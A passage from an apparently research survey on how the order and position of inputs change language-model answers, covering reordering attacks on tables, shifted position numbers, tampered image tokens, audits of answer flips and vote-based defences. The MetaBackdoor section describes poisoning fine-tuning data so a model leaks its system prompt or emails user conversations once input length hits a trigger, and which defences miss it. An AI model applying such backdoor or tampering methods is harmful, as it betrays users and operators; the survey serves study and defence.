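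Surprisingly, trying 20 random orders did little more damage than trying one. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.33 on WTQ with one random order and 0.30 when the search chose from 20. If every answer were either right or wrong, this would mean that about nine in ten of the questions it got right in one random order were ones it got right in all 20. That fits the idea that random orders are all bad for the same reason. But the search may have picked the order with the highest loss, which isn't always the one with the lowest score from the judge. GPT-4o's results varied more between random orders. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.78 with one random order and to 0.65 with the worst of 20.

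Dong and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model, using the sports attendance example. After the attack, attention from the answer's tokens to the correct competition's name fell to less than a quarter of its previous level, and attention to the correct attendance figure fell to less than a third. Dong and colleagues conclude that the new layout misdirects the model's search for evidence. However, this is only one example, and the model's answer after the attack copies out seven of the table's nine data rows, so its tokens would spread their attention over many rows whatever the reason for the error.

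### Harmful positions in recent models

The position of the important rows can matter even when a model has no sorted order to rely on. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models tables with faulty entries, such as missing values or outliers, and asked them to find the rows whose errors could affect the answer to a question. The researchers moved these rows through the table as a single block. The score is the share of tables in which the model found every such row.

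| Model | Faulty rows near the top | Faulty rows near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

The models also found all the faulty rows 8 to 16 percentage points less often when the rows were far apart than when they were close together, even though the rows' average position was the same. Moving the rows from the top of the table to the bottom still had an effect when the models could inspect the table with Python code, but a smaller one.

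These results suggest that an attacker could use a simple method that needs no gradients, putting the rows that matter near the top of the table and spreading them out. This would not work on every task. *FREB-TQA* found the opposite pattern when older systems had to look up a single cell, with accuracy falling as the row with the answer moved down the table. An attacker would therefore have to know which kind of task the model was doing.

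### What the gradient attack requires

The table attack needs gradients, so it works only on models whose weights the attacker has. It depends much less on knowing the right answer, since a variant without the reference answer lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on WTQ to 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the main version.

For closed models, the group tested only random orders, reversals and the evolutionary search. On WTQ, the evolutionary search lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.95 to 0.63 and Gemini 2.5's from 0.88 to 0.60. These are large drops for a method that needs only 30 queries, but they don't show how far a gradient attack could lower the same models' scores.

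An attacker could try to get around this by finding a damaging layout on an open model and using it on a closed one. Dong and colleagues state in their introduction that the layouts transfer between model families, but they report no test of this and later leave transfer to closed models for future work. Lu and colleagues found only weak transfer for the order of demonstrations, which is a reason to doubt the claim. However, a layout that does harm mainly by breaking up a sorted table might well work on many models.

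The attack also chooses a new layout for each question. Someone who publishes a table must pick one layout before knowing what readers will ask, and a layout that makes one question hard to answer may leave another easy. Dong and colleagues did not measure how much damage a single layout can do across many questions about the same table.

The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst layout either, because it follows gradients through blended tables, and the most damaging blend may not round to the most damaging real layout. *PEARL* could compare its P-Net with an exhaustive search because six demonstrations have only 720 orders. A similar check is possible for small tables, since a table with four data rows and three columns has only 144 layouts, but Dong and colleagues do not report one. Their scores under attack are therefore upper limits on the scores under the worst layout.

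## Attacks on position numbers inside the model and its serving system

Reordering a table or a set of demonstrations changes the visible text, but an attacker with access to the serving software, the training data or the network can exploit token positions without changing that text.

### Shifting every position number

Changed position numbers can do harm even without an intentional attack. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave models ordinary sentences but started the numbering late, for example numbering the tokens 101, 102 and 103 instead of 1, 2 and 3. The models all used learned absolute encodings, with one vector per position number.

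In one test, the models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Every model family except RoBERTa did much worse after a shift in position numbers. The group also tested OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on six tasks. Accuracy fell on most of them, by 2% to 40% with five demonstrations in the prompt and by more with none. The larger models lost more accuracy. A shift occasionally improved results, so an attacker could not rely on it to do damage.

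A likely cause is that such inputs are rare in these models' training. Position 101 normally has 100 tokens before it, but in this test it had only one or two. In a causal model, the position information from the mask also conflicts with the position number. RoBERTa has no causal mask, which may be why it was affected less.

Adding the same offset to every position number doesn't affect a model with a purely relative encoding, because the distances between tokens stay the same. The causal mask doesn't depend on position numbers, so every attention weight is unchanged. Under an absolute encoding, the offset gives each token a new position vector, and the attention score between two tokens can change. *SHAPE* (2021) therefore proposed shifting positions by a random offset during training, so that a model with absolute encodings learns to rely on distances.

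Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, confirmed the difference on 33 public models. They shifted position numbers in ways that can happen in ordinary serving, for example when software adds filler tokens before a short prompt or reuses stored computation for the start of a long one. A shift of 256 positions lowered the accuracy of the 12 models with absolute encodings by up to 52 percentage points. The 21 models with rotary encoding (RoPE) or ALiBi changed only 40 of their 948,000 answers across all the shifts tested.

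Relative encodings protect only against shifts that preserve the distances between tokens. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts whose first part kept its usual position numbers while the rest started 64 positions later. This gap changed accuracy by up to 44 points and affected models with all three kinds of encoding. The 2022 study created a similar gap by keeping the first special token at position 1 and shifting everything after it. A relative encoding would have been exposed to that gap too, so the study's results do not come purely from a uniform shift.

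Rounding can also break the symmetry. Many models run in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a uniform shift changed the attention weights of Llama-2-7B in bfloat16 but not in a 32-bit format, and that most of the change came from the first token. The effect on answers seems small for rotary models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that these models' accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of its unshifted level, excluding one model that could hardly do the tasks. The ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points in bfloat16 at a shift of 1,024, probably because their software computes the distance penalty from absolute positions, where rounding errors grow with the position number.

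### A backdoor that responds to length

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and activates later with a trigger. The trigger is usually something in the text, such as a rare word. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen et al., May 2026) instead uses the number of tokens in the input. The model misbehaves when that number reaches a chosen threshold, falls within a chosen range or equals a chosen value.

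The attacker in this study supplies a small part of the data that a company uses to fine-tune a model. They can't alter the weights, the training procedure or the deployed system. After deployment, the attacker can send the model an input of the right length, or an ordinary user's conversation can grow to that length.

The researchers mainly tested four small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B, which they trained to sort news articles by topic. When the length condition was met, the backdoored models gave the attacker's chosen label at least 96% of the time, while a clean Gemma model gave it 25% of the time. Performance on other inputs barely fell, and Gemma's accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.0%. The drop on MMLU was larger, at about 5.6 points, which a careful owner might notice. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

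Wen and colleagues also trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from an application's developer, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in all trials at 67 tokens or more. The behaviour therefore sets in gradually, and an owner could discover it by accident with inputs slightly shorter than 64 tokens.

In another test, the model tried to email the user's conversation to the attacker in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700, though only 32 conversations were that long. An attempt counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the test shows that a growing conversation can trigger the behaviour, but not that the attacker would receive the whole history.

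To find out what a Gemma model with a trigger at 90 tokens was responding to, the researchers gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers.

| Change to the position numbers | Inputs given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| Distances between tokens doubled | 81.7% |
| Distances between tokens tripled | 100% |

The model therefore responds to the distances between tokens, as expected with rotary encoding. Someone who controlled the serving software could set off the backdoor on a short input by stretching the position numbers. Repeating the test on a clean model would show whether stretching alone pushes answers towards that label. Reordering the input should not disable the backdoor, because the length stays the same.

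### Defences against the length trigger

Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences, including ONION and BAIT. ONION deletes words that look out of place, but this attack involves no such words. ONION's most aggressive setting lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, which searches a model for suspicious outputs, failed to find the backdoor.

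STRIP, which mixes other text into an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant, worked in some cases. With a trigger at 90 tokens, it clearly exposed the backdoor on inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, because the added text pushed them well past the trigger. On inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one.

Further fine-tuning on unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The model still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of cases, while its accuracy on the new task looked normal. Correctly labelled training examples that meet the length condition can also weaken the attack. Adding 100 of them cut the success rate to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a threshold.

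The researchers suggest testing a model on similar content at many lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. They did not try this, but it targets the trigger directly. The tests would need to include long inputs, since an attacker could choose a length that ordinary tests never reach.

### Image tokens altered in transit

In some systems that answer questions about images, a vision encoder on a device turns the image into a list of vectors, called image tokens, and sends them to a language model in the cloud. *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) studied an attacker on the network between the device and the cloud who can change these tokens but has no access to either part of the model.

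The attacker can permute some of the tokens, replace them with zeros (masking), add random noise, or reverse the sign of every number in them. The table gives accuracy on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The middle columns are for attacks on a random 10% of the tokens, and the last column is for permuting all of them.

| Model | No attack | Permuted | Masked | Noise | Signs reversed | All tokens permuted |
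|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.9% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 66.8% | 35.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7% | 83.1% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 19.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 26.4% |

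Permuting 10% of the tokens lowered scores by at most 2.2 points on three of the four benchmarks, including OCRBench. On the fourth, a set of visual maths problems called MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score fell from 47.3% to 27.9%. That result is doubtful, because the 72-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one even without an attack.

Reversing signs did far more damage to the Qwen models, but it would also be easier to notice. It cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMBench to 0%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

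Permuting image tokens or their position numbers in the language model does little harm because the vision encoder has already put position information into each token. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the horizontal positions inside the encoder while leaving the image unchanged. Three models then answered 84% to 93% of questions about left and right as they would for a mirrored image. Some of these changes came from general disruption, since other rearrangements of the encoder's positions also changed many answers. Mirroring the position numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the mirrored image. Mirroring the order of the image tokens had a similarly small effect.

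This doesn't explain why permuting all the tokens hurt InternVL so much more than Qwen. One possible reason is that InternVL cuts large images into tiles and encodes each tile separately. A token can then carry its position within a tile but not the tile's position in the image, which the language model has to get from the order of the tokens. Cui and colleagues found that an earlier InternVL model uses the order of its tiles. Losing that order would matter most for reading text, and InternVL's scores on MMBench fell much less, to between 70% and 76%.

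Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not propose a way to detect the attack. Response time is unlikely to reveal it, because even their slowest method, which picks the most influential tokens, takes about 36 milliseconds, while sending the tokens over a 5G network takes about 1.7 seconds.

### What access each attack needs

Reordering a prompt requires only the ability to write or edit part of it. Attacks on position numbers inside the model or its serving system require access that most users don't have, and ordinary security checks can stop some of these attacks.

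| Attack | Access needed | Would an ordinary integrity check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a prompt | Permission to write part of the prompt | No, unless the system knows the original order |
| Changing position numbers | Control of the serving software | Yes, if a separate system verifies the software or the numbers |
| Planting a length trigger | A contribution to the training data | Not if the poisoned data came from an approved supplier |
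| Permuting image tokens in transit | A place on the network path, with the ability to alter messages | Yes, if the connection detects altered messages |

For plain text, position numbers normally start at a fixed value and rise by one per token, so software can easily check for shifts, gaps and stretching. The check has to run outside the attacker's control. An attacker who controls the serving software could simply rewrite the model's answers, so changing position numbers would mainly help them hide, because logs of the prompt would look normal. For most operators, a padding or caching bug is probably a more likely cause of wrong position numbers than an attack, and the same check would catch it.

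A checksum on the model's weights shows whether the file has changed, but it does not help against *MetaBackdoor* because the company trains the backdoor into its own model, so the checksum matches. Records of where each training example came from would help to trace the attacker afterwards, but finding the backdoor requires testing the model on inputs of different lengths.

Standard encrypted connections, such as those that protect web traffic, detect any change to a message, including a change of order. The attack on image tokens therefore works only if the connection lacks this protection or the attacker has bypassed it. A filter that checks only token values could spot zeros or unusually large numbers, but it would miss a permutation, which changes only the order of the tokens.

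## How much order still changes answers in current models and deployed systems

Order can change answers in deployed systems without any attacker, because ordinary software decides how the input is arranged.

### Where the order comes from

In a system that looks up documents before answering, the search engine sets the order of the documents. A newly indexed page or an update to the ranking formula can change that order even when the answer to the question hasn't changed. In an example from Paruchuri and colleagues, a model had to name the film in which Freida Pinto played Usha Vance. Given the same evidence in three orders, it gave three different answers, only one of which was correct.

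AI agents receive a list of tools, such as a calendar or a search function, and later the results those tools return. The software that schedules the tools decides the order of both. If it passes on results as they arrive, a slow connection can change which result the model reads first, and the agent may act differently on two runs of the same task.

Many developers use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and the program that builds the prompt decides which answer comes first. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that such judges show position bias. For example, a judge might pick answer X when X comes first, but pick answer Y when the two are swapped. Swapping the order also reversed some of the commercial model Jev's verdicts on pairs of political statements.

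A judge's small bias toward the first answer can distort a comparison between two models if the program never swaps the order of their answers. Suppose the models are equally good, 20% of the comparisons are too close to call, and the judge gives all of those to the first answer. A model whose answers always come first then wins 60% of the comparisons, 40% on merit and 20% because of its position.

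Evaluation software sets the order of answer options in a benchmark, so two laboratories that use different software can report different scores for the same model on the same questions.

### The FACET-PROBE audit

Paruchuri and colleagues measured several of these effects in FACET-PROBE, an audit published in June 2026. They tested 18 models that read both text and images: six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 12 open models with 0.8 to 38 billion parameters. They used 70 to 200 questions from each of 12 datasets. Depending on the dataset, they reordered answer options, short passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, or a mixture of text and images. Each model received each question six times, in a different order each time where enough orders existed, for a total of over 400,000 trials.

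The table shows the flip rates of eight models and the average of all 18.

| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
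| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 30% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average, with 13.4% of questions flipped. A question counts as flipped if even one of its six answers differs, so any two orders can disagree less often than that. If exactly one answer differed on every flipped question, two orders picked at random would disagree on a third of those questions, or about 4.5% of all questions. This is the minimum, and the figure is higher when the six answers are more evenly split.

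The columns are hard to compare because they use different datasets and scoring. A change of wording could count as a flip for passages and documents, but only a change of meaning counted for mixed text and images.

More capable models flipped less. The rank correlation between capability and average flip rate was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that every more capable model had a lower flip rate. Part of this correlation arises because Paruchuri and colleagues estimated capability from the same answers they used to count flips, and a model that gets every question right can't flip. Larger models did not always flip less. InternVL3.5 had an average flip rate of 39% with 38 billion parameters and 38% with 14 billion.

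These figures describe models available in May 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. The trend suggests that the newer models flip less often, but it can't show by how much.

### How much of this is noise

The researchers ran the same-order control, sending an identical prompt six times, only on the two Gemini models at temperature 0. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reordering the options accounted for roughly 51% to 75% of the flip rate, and noise could explain the rest. With passages of medical evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 20% of questions when the order changed and on 11% when it did not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 21% and 15%.

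In a looser check of all six commercial models, three identical calls disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 19% to 31% for the other five. That is a lot of noise, but it doesn't seem to account for the flip rates, which changed by no more than 4 percentage points when Paruchuri and colleagues took the majority answer from three calls for each order.

### Two cases where order barely mattered

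When each request clearly pointed to one tool, reordering the tool descriptions changed the Gemini models' choice on none of 200 items. On a harder set of requests, reordering changed the choice on 52% of items for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3 Flash, though some of those changes may be noise.

Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt changed at most 0.5% of the Gemini models' answers to school maths problems, but 32% to 54% of their answers to a set of programming problems. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that a programming problem has many acceptable solutions, so the order of the demonstrations may only affect which one the model writes.

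Both results fit the evidence from multiple-choice questions, where answers flip mostly when a model rates two options about equally. A developer who tests an agent only on clear-cut requests could therefore conclude that order doesn't matter, then find that it changes the agent's behaviour on ambiguous ones.

### Stated confidence is a poor warning

A model's own confidence would be a cheap way to find unstable answers if it tracked them. To test this, Paruchuri and colleagues gave seven models three passages of medical evidence one at a time and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 after each. They then compared the flip rate with the doubt the model had expressed:

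mismatch = flip rate − (1 − confidence)

If a model is 90% confident on average but keeps the same answer on only 60% of questions, the mismatch is 30 points. The measured mismatch ranged from 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62 points for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

This measure makes models look more overconfident than they are, because it compares confidence in one answer with the flip rate across several. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time under each of six orders, independently. It gets all six right on only 53% of questions and flips on about 47%, so the mismatch is 37 points even though its confidence is accurate. Under the same assumption, a model with accurate confidence can't have a mismatch above about 58 points, so ChatGPT 5.4-mini's larger mismatch probably reflects some real overconfidence.

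The models' explanations may not give much warning either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 126 flips by their apparent cause, it attributed 58% to the answering model finding reasons in the content for whichever answer it gave, and far fewer to a fixed preference for a position. This is weak evidence, since Gemini saw only short excerpts of the answers and two other judge models often assigned different labels.

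### Steady accuracy can hide changing answers

Shuffling answer options now has little effect on the average accuracy of leading models. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, shuffled the options of 6,235 exam questions for 12 models. Each model's accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.4 fell from 80.5% to 78.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.1% to 79.8%.

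These small differences don't show that individual answers stayed the same, as Hanna and Feng's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 illustrate.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than flips. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question in slot A, then B, C and D, and compared accuracy between the best and worst slots. When the models answered directly, the difference was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. In a second test, one of 20 documents contained the answer, and moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy in English by only 2.1 points.

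Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but other languages are an exception. On Chinese versions of the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 20.8 points between slots, even with an instruction to think step by step. The study also provides little evidence about the newest models, since GPT-5.2 is older than the OpenAI models in FACET-PROBE.

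### Reordering and moving images

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compare the effects of reordering and noise in models that read images. They had found image tasks on which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. To test whether the order of the options was responsible, they reordered the options in six of the strongest cases and also reran the original order on different hardware.

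The smaller model stayed ahead in all 11 reordered runs. Its lead varied by up to 11 questions between runs in the same order. Saxena and colleagues describe the effects of reordering as about as large as this variation, which is true in most cases. On a jigsaw task with 150 questions, however, reversing the options cut Qwen3-VL-4B's lead over the 32-billion-parameter model from 30 questions to 9. The lead is also a total over many questions, so it can hide flips in individual answers, as average accuracy can.

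The position of the image can matter far more than the order of the options. In November, Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, tested seven open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, moving only the image and keeping the text in the same order. Zhang took the most probable option letter as each model's answer instead of having the model write one, so random sampling played no part.

| Position of the image | Answers that differ from image first | Accuracy |
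|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | – | 70.8% |
| Between the instructions and the question | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| Between the question and the options | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| After the options | 41.0% | 52.2% |

The causal mask is a likely explanation. If the image comes last, the question and option tokens can't attend to it, so only the few tokens after the image can combine it with the text. Training probably matters too, since the loss varied widely between model families. With the image last, answers changed on 28% of questions for the four Qwen models and 59% for the other three. The developer who writes the prompt template decides where the image goes, and the user may not know its position.

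### Longer reasoning

Li and colleagues describe reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. In their multiple-choice tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was less affected by the position of the correct answer when its thinking mode was on. DeepSeek-V4 was affected so little with thinking mode off that there was almost no room for improvement.

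*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) compares questions within each model and reaches a less favourable conclusion. In 12 of 13 combinations of models and benchmarks, answers depended more on position when the chain of thought was longer, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy. The models included DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and several much smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1's average bias score was only 0.019, but it rose to 0.071 for the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

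Hard questions could cause both the long reasoning and the bias. To test whether longer reasoning itself increases the bias, the researchers cut chains of thought off at different points and had the model continue. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that moved to an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at early cut-off points to 32% at late ones. The test may not fully rule out the effect of question difficulty, because only long chains have late cut-off points, and those chains may come from harder questions.

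The effect on small models can be large. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias in choices that depend on a model's attitude to risk. Asking for an explanation before the choice raised the estimate for Ministral 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in the last case from 0.17 to 2.63. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimate went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the position preference reversed and became stronger.

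A strong model can become more stable overall when it reasons, even if the questions that need the longest reasoning remain its least stable, so these results conflict less than they seem to. In FACET-PROBE, a larger reasoning allowance reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips on hard medical questions but made no difference on easier ones. A long chain of thought is therefore better treated as a sign of a difficult question than as a guarantee that the answer won't depend on order.

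### One answer from many items

People also give a model a long list and ask for one overall answer, such as whether most of a company's reviews are positive. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (October 2026) tested 15 models on this kind of task. Each prompt contained 2,000 short, unlabelled texts, 1,100 of one type and 900 of another, and the model had to name the more common type. In one version the texts were positive and negative statements, and in another they were maths problems with odd and even answers. The researchers kept only texts that two models had classified correctly when given them one at a time, so each was easy by itself.

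They arranged the same texts in seven patterns. One was a random shuffle, and the other six placed texts according to their type, for example with the whole majority at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst pattern | Prompts without a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 40 points | 1% |
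| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% | 47 points | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 70 points | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 90 points | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64% | 91 points | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 50 points | 89% |

All 15 models had gaps of at least 40 points. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 mean little, because both often ran out of space before answering and gave no valid answer to about nine in ten prompts. Chance also widens the gaps a little, because most patterns had only 30 prompts. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on every pattern could easily show a gap of 20 points between the best and worst of the seven patterns, but would be very unlikely to show one of 40 or more.

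The models were generally most accurate when the majority came first, possibly because they often focused on the early texts. Chen and colleagues read 222 chains of thought that led to wrong answers, and 72% mainly discussed consecutive texts from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200.

A model can do fairly well on shuffled lists even if its accuracy differs hugely between ordering patterns. Suppose it counts only the first 200 texts, but counts them perfectly. It is always right when the majority comes first and always wrong when the majority comes last, a gap of 100 percentage points. In a random shuffle, the first 200 texts contain about 110 from the majority, and the model is right over 90% of the time.

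Real lists are often sorted, however. A file of reviews may run from five stars to one, which puts the positive reviews first. The effect also appeared in lists of only 100 texts, though it was generally smaller. Instructions to process every text, or to count in groups, did not reliably help the three models that received them.

### Leaderboards

Leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores, which depend on the evaluation software's settings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of settings. It varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method, using only settings that appear in published evaluations. The software either read the answer the model wrote or scored each option by how probable its text was as a continuation of the question. Gemma 4 31B scored between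 31% and 89%, depending on the settings.

Option order had a smaller effect than prompt format or scoring method, but the effect was still substantial. The models averaged about 75% with the standard settings. On average, they got 60% of the questions right under all six orders of the options, a drop of about 15 points, compared with 40% under all the prompt formats and 31% under both scoring methods. The scoring-method result is somewhat less comparable, because the probability-based version doesn't show the model a list of options, which makes it a different task.

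The standard order may also have favoured some models. It put the correct answer first in 679 of the questions, which helps any model that tends to choose the first option.

Four of the 12 models came first under at least one combination of settings. Two of them led only once each, by one question and by three, and the other two led under all the remaining combinations. Parupudi also found that neighbouring models on the leaderboard were tied on the questions that both answered consistently under all 26 combinations. A pair of models often had only 75 to 158 such questions, so a tie on them gives little evidence about which model is better.

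The rankings combine all three kinds of setting, so they don't show how often option order alone would change the leader. A leaderboard would have to publish results for several orders to show that. Companies don't usually report such results for their own models either. Paruchuri and colleagues found no flip rates in the official documentation of the models they audited.

### Accidents and attacks

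The evidence for accidental failures is much stronger than the evidence for attacks on deployed systems. An honest evaluator could choose any of Parupudi's settings, and FACET-PROBE picked its orders at random. Researchers have shown that deliberately reordering answer options, demonstrations or tables can lower accuracy, but they did so in their own tests, usually with access to the correct answers. None of this work describes a real attacker who used reordering against a deployed system.

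A lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an operator who found a wrong answer would probably blame the model.

An attacker who could choose between ordinary orders would gain only a modest advantage against the best models. In FACET-PROBE's tests of the two Gemini models, accuracy was 62.9% with a single order and 58.0% with the worst of the six orders. Long lists look like an easier target. Someone who can decide which reviews appear first can influence a summary of all of them without access to the model or an answer key.

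## Defences that leave the model unchanged: voting, calibration and a fixed order

A program can defend against reordering without changing the model. It rearranges the input, calls the model once or several times, and then combines or corrects the answers. Many of these defences work even on closed models, but their main drawback is the extra model calls.

### Voting over every order

The most thorough defence against reordered answer options is to prompt the model with the k options in all k! orders and return the option it chose most often. Reordering the options doesn't change this set of prompts, so the vote has the same result, and therefore the same accuracy, under attack. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that the program doesn't use the incoming order to break ties.

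Zong and colleagues tested the vote on MMLU against their own attack. They also tried a confidence vote, which returns the answer with the highest probability in any of the 24 orders.

| Model | Original order | Under attack | Majority vote | Confidence vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.91% | 6.17% | 33.64% | 22.62% |
| Llama2-70B | 64.68% | 33.16% | 65.37% | 64.20% |
| InternLM-20B | 59.14% | 29.52% | 60.33% | 64.80% |
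| WizardLM-13B | 48.60% | 15.87% | 30.17% | 37.81% |
| Falcon-7B | 31.66% | 2.49% | 4.38% | 21.10% |

The majority vote recovered about 79% of the accuracy that Llama2-7B lost under attack and raised Llama2-70B slightly above its original accuracy. Zong and colleagues were still disappointed, because most of the nine models they tested stayed below their original accuracy.

Voting can lower accuracy because it selects the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose that on every four-option question, a model picks the right option in 10 of the 24 possible orders and the same wrong option in the other 14. Its average accuracy is 42%, but the vote is always wrong. A right answer chosen in fewer than a quarter of the orders can't win, since some other option must have more than a quarter. Llama2-7B chose the right answer that rarely on 27% of the questions, and InternLM-20B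 on 18%.

Falcon-7B's 4.38% looks too low to reflect its knowledge. The model strongly prefers slot A, and a model that always picks slot A gives each option exactly six of the 24 votes, which is a tie. If ties counted as errors, that would explain the score.

Voting over every order takes 24 calls for four options and 40,320 for eight, which would need over 11 hours at one call per second. It is much more practical when a model judges which of two answers is better, because one extra call covers both orders. The program can record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

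### Voting over fewer orders

A vote can use fewer model calls by covering only the rotations of the order it receives, which takes one call per option. This vote is only partly invariant to order. The 24 orders of four options form six groups of four rotations, and an attacker who picks an order from another group changes the prompts that the program votes over. The attacker still has six choices with four options and 5,040 with eight.

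The program can instead draw a few orders at random. Reordering the input then gives an attacker no advantage, because the program shuffles it anyway. But two identical requests can still get different answers, because the program draws new orders for each one.

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a small model they had trained to return a probability for each option, as Jev does. They averaged the probabilities over the orders, which uses more information than counting votes. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro questions with ten options, where voting over every order would take more than 3.6 million calls per question. Worst-case accuracy here counts a question as correct only if the answer is right in all ten tests, each of which starts from a different order.

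| Method | Calls per question | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 38.7% | 21.6% |
| Two random orders | 2 | 39.5% | 26.3% |
| Four random orders | 4 | 40.0% | 29.8% |
| Eight random orders | 8 | 40.4% | 32.6% |
| All ten rotations | 10 | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Shortlist, then rotations | About 10 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

Each doubling of the number of random orders helped less than the one before. Ten rotations did slightly worse than eight random orders, probably because rotating a list keeps most neighbouring items together. Rotations did better on MMLU, which has four options per question, where four rotations left a gap of 2.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy, compared with 4.3 for four random orders. Some of the starting orders in that test may have been rotations of one another, which would make rotations look better than they are.

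The shortlist method in the last row is exactly invariant to the order of the options because neither of its two steps depends on that order. The model first scores each option separately. The program then keeps the most likely ones, puts them in a fixed order and averages over the rotations of that shorter list. The method becomes slow when the shortlist is long. On a task with 151 options, it needed about 98 calls, and the median response time rose from 0.04 to 2.8 seconds.

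### Combining rankings

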